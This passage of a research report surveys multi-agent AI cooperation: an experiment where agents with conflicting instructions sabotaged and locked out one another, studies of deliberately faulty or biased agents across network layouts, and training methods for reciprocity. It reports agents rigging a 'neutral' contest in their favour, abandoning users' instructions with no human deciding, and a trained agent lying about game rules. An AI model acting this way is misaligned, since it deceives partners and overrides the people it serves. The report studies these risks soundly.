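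All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the outcomes into four types: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all agreed on a solution; and unsettled conflict.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many successful cases, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

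Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some episodes, one of its agents locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. In several others, the agents settled the matter with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour it. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents had cooperated, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and no human had made that decision.

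### Faulty members in different layouts

A swarm may also contain an agent that makes mistakes or gives bad answers deliberately. The layout affects how far the damage spreads, but two studies that use similar names for their layouts reach nearly opposite rankings:

| | Hierarchical | Flat | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues: fall in performance with one faulty agent** | 5.5% | 10.5% | 23.7% |
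| **Zhou and colleagues: tasks completed despite a faulty message** | 3.2% | 53.0% | 3.3% |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent introduce errors in each of six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. In the hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent saw several agents' answers to the same problem, so it could notice when one was wrong. The systems also differed in their prompts and number of agents, so the layout may not explain all of the difference in their results.

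The second study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), kept the agents unchanged but lost, delayed or damaged messages between them. In its hierarchical layout, a single worker reported to a supervisor, which had nothing to compare the report with. Its flat layout was a chain with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. When the usual message carrying that evidence was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other layouts', but it had almost no advantage when an earlier message was lost.

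Both results depend on whether the deciding agent has a second source. A second copy of a worker's report protects against a lost message, but repeats any mistake the worker made. A report from a second worker can expose that mistake, unless both workers make the same one.

The position of the faulty agent matters too. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced some answers in teams of five identical agents with openly sexist ones and tracked how many later decisions changed. The agents had to predict things such as a person's income. With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, the results were:

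- In a star, a biased answer from the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Biased answers from one to three outer agents changed almost none of the centre's final decisions, and those from all four changed about 13.5%.
- In a chain, a biased answer from the first agent changed 25% of the second agent's decisions, and one from the second changed 32% of the third's.
- Among fully connected peers, there was little change until four of the five gave biased answers, and even then only about 12% of decisions changed.

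Huang and colleagues likewise found that errors by an agent that assigned work did more harm than errors by one that carried it out. A coordinator can therefore protect a swarm from faulty workers, but the swarm then depends heavily on the coordinator.

Two changes helped the weaker layouts in that study: telling every agent that it could challenge the others' results, and adding an agent that checked and corrected all messages. In a three-agent chain, a faulty programmer agent cut the programming score from 76 to 43, and the two changes together brought it back to 75.

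The effect of layout looks larger in the study by Kim and colleagues, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused. By that measure, failures multiplied errors by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator, 7.8 among peers and 17.2 among agents that worked separately and had their results joined without checking. But the rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

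### Why containing errors differs from sustaining cooperation

A communication layout that limits the spread of errors can still be bad for cooperation. Agents trying to find the right answer will correct a mistake once they notice it, but agents that notice a defector may copy it if defecting benefits the defector.

The table compares the error results with the theory of fixed networks from earlier in the report. The last column gives the critical ratio for five agents that play the donation game with their neighbours and copy them under death–birth updating and weak selection.

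| | What happens to errors | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ring** | Often pass from agent to agent | 6 |
| **Fully connected peers** | Outvoted unless most agents share them | None |
| **Star** | The centre resists a few faulty outer agents but spreads its own errors | None |

When all agents are connected to each other, each can compare many answers, which helps it reject bad ones, but cooperators cannot form clusters. In a ring, cooperators can cluster, but each agent sees few other answers that could help it notice a mistake.

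The result that selection never favours cooperation on a star assumes that agents copy neighbours with higher payoffs and that each agent has its own payoff. It therefore doesn't apply to every swarm in which one coordinator directs a group of workers. In many swarms, the coordinator starts the workers, gives them instructions and shuts them down when they finish, so no worker's behaviour spreads to the others. If the agents all serve one owner's goal, they also have no separate payoffs.

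The result is relevant when workers belong to different owners and the coordinator learns from whichever worker appears to do best. Suppose some workers use extra tokens to check their results, which benefits the whole project. A coordinator that ranks workers by tokens used per task will prefer those that skip the checks and may tell new workers to skip them too.

A coordinator that can see what each worker contributes can pay for help, an option the theorem does not cover. If checking costs a worker c and is worth b to the coordinator, any payment between c and b leaves both better off. But the coordinator must be able to tell whether a worker really checked, or workers will collect the payment and skip the work.

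## Training populations: which agents learn together

Developers can influence how agents treat one another before deployment. In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted that AI companies would increasingly train copies of a model to interact, instead of scripting each copy's role in a prompt. They were much less certain about agents from rival companies.

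When agents learn together, their training has its own population structure. What an agent learns depends on which partners it practises with, how the training matches them, and which agents' rewards change which agents' behaviour.

### Learning from copies

In self-play, an agent's partner is always a copy of itself, which is full assortment (r = 1). If a developer made several versions of a model, played each against itself and kept the one with the highest score, cooperation would win whenever b is greater than c.

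Most reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the copy that took it earned more than expected, rather than comparing whole versions in this way. It treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. In a single-round donation game, a copy that cooperates loses c, and the benefit b counts as its partner's reward, so training makes cooperation less likely.

Suppose training adds a fraction s of the partner's reward to each copy's own, where s ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (fully shared). Cooperating then changes a copy's reward by sb − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, training reinforces cooperation if s is above one third, the same threshold as for assortment.

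Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models both ways. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player, chosen at random, and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only half of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they have to talk. If the player who values the coins more always takes them all, both average 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

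Selfish self-play led to greedy behaviour in every model family tested, both in this game and in two simpler ones. Agents trained with a shared reward, built on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, earned 49.9 when they played each other. When they played the selfishly trained agents, they earned 17.5 and the selfish agents earned 50.6.

Shared-reward self-play leaves agents vulnerable to partners who cheat, because no agent in it cheats for long. An agent that always cooperates and one that stops when a partner cheats behave identically as long as every partner cooperates, so training does not favour the second.

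Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves can also protect themselves against a defector, but they stop cooperating when they do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected. Their perfect self-play scores did not predict this change.

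### A pool with some defectors

Adding defectors to the training pool gives an agent a reason to respond to them. Suppose a share q of its partners reciprocate, which means they cooperate first and then copy the agent's last move, and the rest always defect. Each game lasts T rounds. With b = 3, c = 1 and T = 10, the agent earns:

| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocate** | T(b − c) = 20 | −c = −1 |
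| **Always defect** | b = 3 | 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | T(b − c) = 20 | −Tc = −10 |

Averaging over the pool, reciprocating beats defecting when

q > c/((T − 1)(b − c)).

For these numbers the threshold is 1/18, or about 6%. It rises to 50% for two-round games, and for single-round games no share of reciprocators is enough. An agent that knows which round is last can do slightly better by defecting in it, so the calculation suits games whose end is uncertain.

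The same table gives the size of the incentive to reciprocate, in points per game:

| Defectors in the pool | Gain over always cooperating | Gain over always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 17 |
| **1%** | 0.09 | 16.8 |
| **10%** | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| **50%** | 4.5 | 8 |
| **90%** | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| **95%** | 8.6 | −0.1 |

With 1% defectors, an agent gains so little from learning to retaliate that random variation between games could hide the benefit. With 95%, the agent does best by defecting against everyone. Reciprocating clearly works better across a wide range between these two levels.

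The range narrows if the pool also contains agents that always cooperate, because defecting against one of them earns 30 and reciprocating earns only 20. If they make up half the pool, the share of reciprocators has to exceed 31%, instead of 6%, for reciprocating to earn more than defecting. Training with unconditional cooperators can therefore teach an agent to exploit others. The calculation assumes that the partners never change, but in most training they are learning too.

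### Matching learners by behaviour

Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested whether matching cooperative learners with each other would help cooperation survive in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). They trained 50 small neural networks, five at a time, in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if a player leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick them too fast.

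Under random matching, selfish learners collected nothing in Cleanup and about 400 apples per game in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking as fast as it can. Assortative matching ranked agents by recent behaviour, such as time spent cleaning, and grouped those with similar ranks, but this made no difference on its own.

Assortment probably failed because an agent's reward for cleaning came too late. Cleaning got the agent more cooperative partners in the next game, but the learning method credited actions only with rewards from the current game. Assortment worked when each agent also had an internal reward that depended on how well the other players were doing. Selection among the agents shaped this internal reward over many games, so it could reward cleaning immediately.

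Wang and colleagues achieved similar results under random matching by giving all five players in a group the same internal reward and selecting that reward by the group's total score. The networks that chose the actions still competed on their individual scores. This resembles competition between groups, except that groups pass on their internal reward rather than their members.

### Learners that choose their partners

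In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), selfish learners chose their partners. They played the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and 1 point was added to each player's payoff. Each agent saw what every other agent had done in its last game and picked one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse.

With random pairing, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, averaged over 14 runs, they went through several stages:

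- At first, nearly all of them defected, because they had not yet learned to choose well.
- From about 2,500 training episodes, they picked cooperators and exploited them.
- From about 5,000, more agents retaliated, and exploitation fell.
- By 10,000, about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.
- After about 15,000, most agents reciprocated and cooperation was stable.

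A developer who stopped at 4,000 episodes would have concluded that partner choice leads agents to learn exploitation. Agents that tried random actions more often moved through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end, and agents that tried too few never reached the cooperative stage.

Reciprocators that punished a defector looked like defectors themselves, so fewer agents chose them. Image scoring has the same flaw. During part of the training, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they avoided this loss while others did the punishing.

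### Tests with unfamiliar partners

An agent can score well in training and still have all of these weaknesses. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 tests in which trained agents meet partners they never practised with. The researchers compare the problem to that of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

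Some tests add a few unfamiliar agents to a group of mostly trained agents to see whether the group keeps cooperating. When the trained agents are the minority, the test shows whether they can fit in with a group's existing customs. A third kind of test fills the whole group with copies of one agent, which reveals whether that agent does well only when others do the remaining jobs.

Leibo and colleagues trained three types of learner on 21 games, with both selfish and shared reward. Agents trained with shared reward did worse on average in the tests. In a stag hunt, two types of learner scored about as well in training with shared reward as with selfish reward, but the ones trained with shared reward did little better than random agents in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained with shared reward did significantly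 better than random.

The researchers also suggest measuring how much the strangers earn, as an early sign of side effects on people. This measurement matters when cooperation is harmful. If a developer trained sellers' agents together, high earnings among the sellers could mean that their agents had learned to fix prices, and the developer could detect this only from the buyers' results.

### Mixed pools that teach cooperation

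*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) showed that selfish learners can reach cooperation if some of them take into account that their partners are learning. The method needed both naive agents, which updated after each batch of games, and learning-aware agents, which observed partners over many games and tried to influence what those partners learned.

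*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that a varied pool of partners could replace this division. The agents, small neural networks with a memory of the current game, played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome were drawn at random. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

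Agents trained in this mixed pool ended up cooperating under both learning methods tested, averaged over ten runs. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting. Agents in the mixed pool also ended up defecting when the researchers told them who their partner was, because they no longer needed to work it out during the game.

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a sequence of steps, which they tested separately:

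1. Fixed strategies vary so much that an agent has to identify its partner from the first few moves and adapt.
2. This makes the agent open to extortion. A partner can make cooperating the agent's best reply while defecting just often enough to take the larger share. New learners trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to do this.
3. When two extorters meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and further training strengthens this until both mostly cooperate.

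The last step was less reliable with one of the two learning methods, and some pairs later went back to defecting. The researchers expect the approach to suit language models, which already adapt to what they read, but they did not test any. They report only an even split between learners and fixed strategies, which does not show how much variety is needed.

Variety in learning speed can have a similar effect. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played one another, with the benefit of cooperation, b, set to twice its cost, c. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The first minus the second measures the agent's reciprocity. An agent that cooperates one more time loses c, but its partner's probability of cooperating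 next rises by the partner's reciprocity, which gives the agent an expected gain of b times that reciprocity. Cooperating therefore raises the agent's payoff only if its partner's reciprocity is above c/b, which is one half here.

The agents started with random strategies, only about one in eight of which reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. All the agents therefore quickly stopped forgiving defection. If they all learned at the same speed, they went on to defect all the time. If their speeds varied widely, the slow learners were still reciprocating strongly after the agents had stopped forgiving, which made cooperation worthwhile again. The population then settled on a strategy that always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. The population was well-mixed, so clusters played no part.

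### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to try to teach language models both to cooperate and to protect themselves. The method reinforces actions that help an agent's partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages those actions if the agent has done worse. The agents also played some games against stored earlier versions of themselves.

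The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round in the coin game, averaged over eight training runs:

| | Partner with shared reward | Selfish partner | Partner with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reward** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Selfish reward** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

These figures also indicate which agents would spread after deployment, when users copy those that earn more. In a well-mixed market, selfish agents always out-earn those with shared reward. Advantage Alignment agents out-earn selfish ones once they make up more than about 10% of the two groups combined, though the exact threshold is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs. Advantage Alignment agents also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, as the calculation for mixed pools would suggest.

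A stricter test is to train a new agent specifically to exploit a finished one. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to lie about the rules, claiming that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this. The new agent learned to cooperate when it was trained against the Advantage Alignment agents.

Training with stored earlier versions of the agents mattered in one of the three games, where agents trained without them became greedy. But when the researchers kept the stored versions and removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy in all three games. Training with earlier versions therefore cannot replace changing what the training rewards. This does not contradict the findings of Weis and colleagues, who used fixed strategies that were far more varied than an agent's earlier versions.

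The method is not yet dependable. In two of the eight runs, the agents still ended up greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which rival companies may not want to share.

### How many exploiters to include

The closest measurement is in *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), where six small neural networks compete for one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. An agent that claims the unit alone gets all of it. If several claim it, part of it is wasted and they share the rest. If none do, the agent with the least so far receives it. A group that takes turns wastes nothing, but one defector that always claims can then take everything.

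Savcı scored each group by how much it wasted when nobody defected and by how much a lone defector could take, where 1 is a fair share and 6 is everything. The results depended on the defectors present in training:

- Three existing methods for teaching fairness, trained without defectors, mostly failed on one count or the other. One let a defector take everything, and another contested every claim and wasted up to 90% of the resource.
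- Savcı's own method, trained against defectors that always claimed, let a new defector take about 1.9 to 2.2 times its fair share.
- The same method, trained against a growing collection of defectors that had themselves learned to exploit it, reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.5 and wasted almost nothing when nobody defected.

Adding the same learned defectors to the existing methods did not make those methods both efficient and safe, so the outcome depended on the agents' objective as well as their partners.

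Even the best agents deterred defectors only if those defectors responded to punishment. Defectors trained to exploit them learned to hold back for three quarters of the game and claim near the end, when little time remained for punishment. A defector that always claimed took 1.3 times its fair share when contests wasted 30% of the resource, and 3.9 times when they wasted 90%. Agents trained in groups of six were slow to notice a single defector when placed in groups of 24, and at the highest level of waste that defector took nearly nine times its fair share.

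Savcı also varied the number of defectors in training. Raising the maximum from two to four of the six agents, which raised the average share from 17% to 33%, hardly changed how much a lone defector could take. But each cooperator was rewarded for the welfare of all the cooperators, so training with more defectors could not have taught them to be selfish. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how many defectors are too many for agents that pursue their own reward.

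In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to judge one another and gained reward from a good reputation. Cooperation fell significantly when 10% of agents ignored reputation, and collapsed at 30%. In the mixed-pool calculation, cooperation tolerates up to 94% defectors in ten-round games, but the reciprocators never change. In the 2025 experiment, the defectors also disrupted the reputations that the other agents were learning from.

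Training against adversaries can have other drawbacks. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) followed language-model agents over several generations of training among agents that tried to manipulate them. The trained agents became somewhat better at choosing whom to cooperate with, but the gains were fragile, and the safest generation was not the most successful at its tasks. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a competitive card game, agents that trained more often against fixed outsiders did best against four unfamiliar opponents but were among the weakest against other trained agents.

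None of these experiments raises the share of exploiters step by step for self-interested agents and measures both how well those agents resist exploitation and how well they still cooperate. Until one does, a developer has to find a suitable share by trial, training agents with several shares and testing each agent with copies of itself, with unconditional cooperators, and with new exploiters trained against it.
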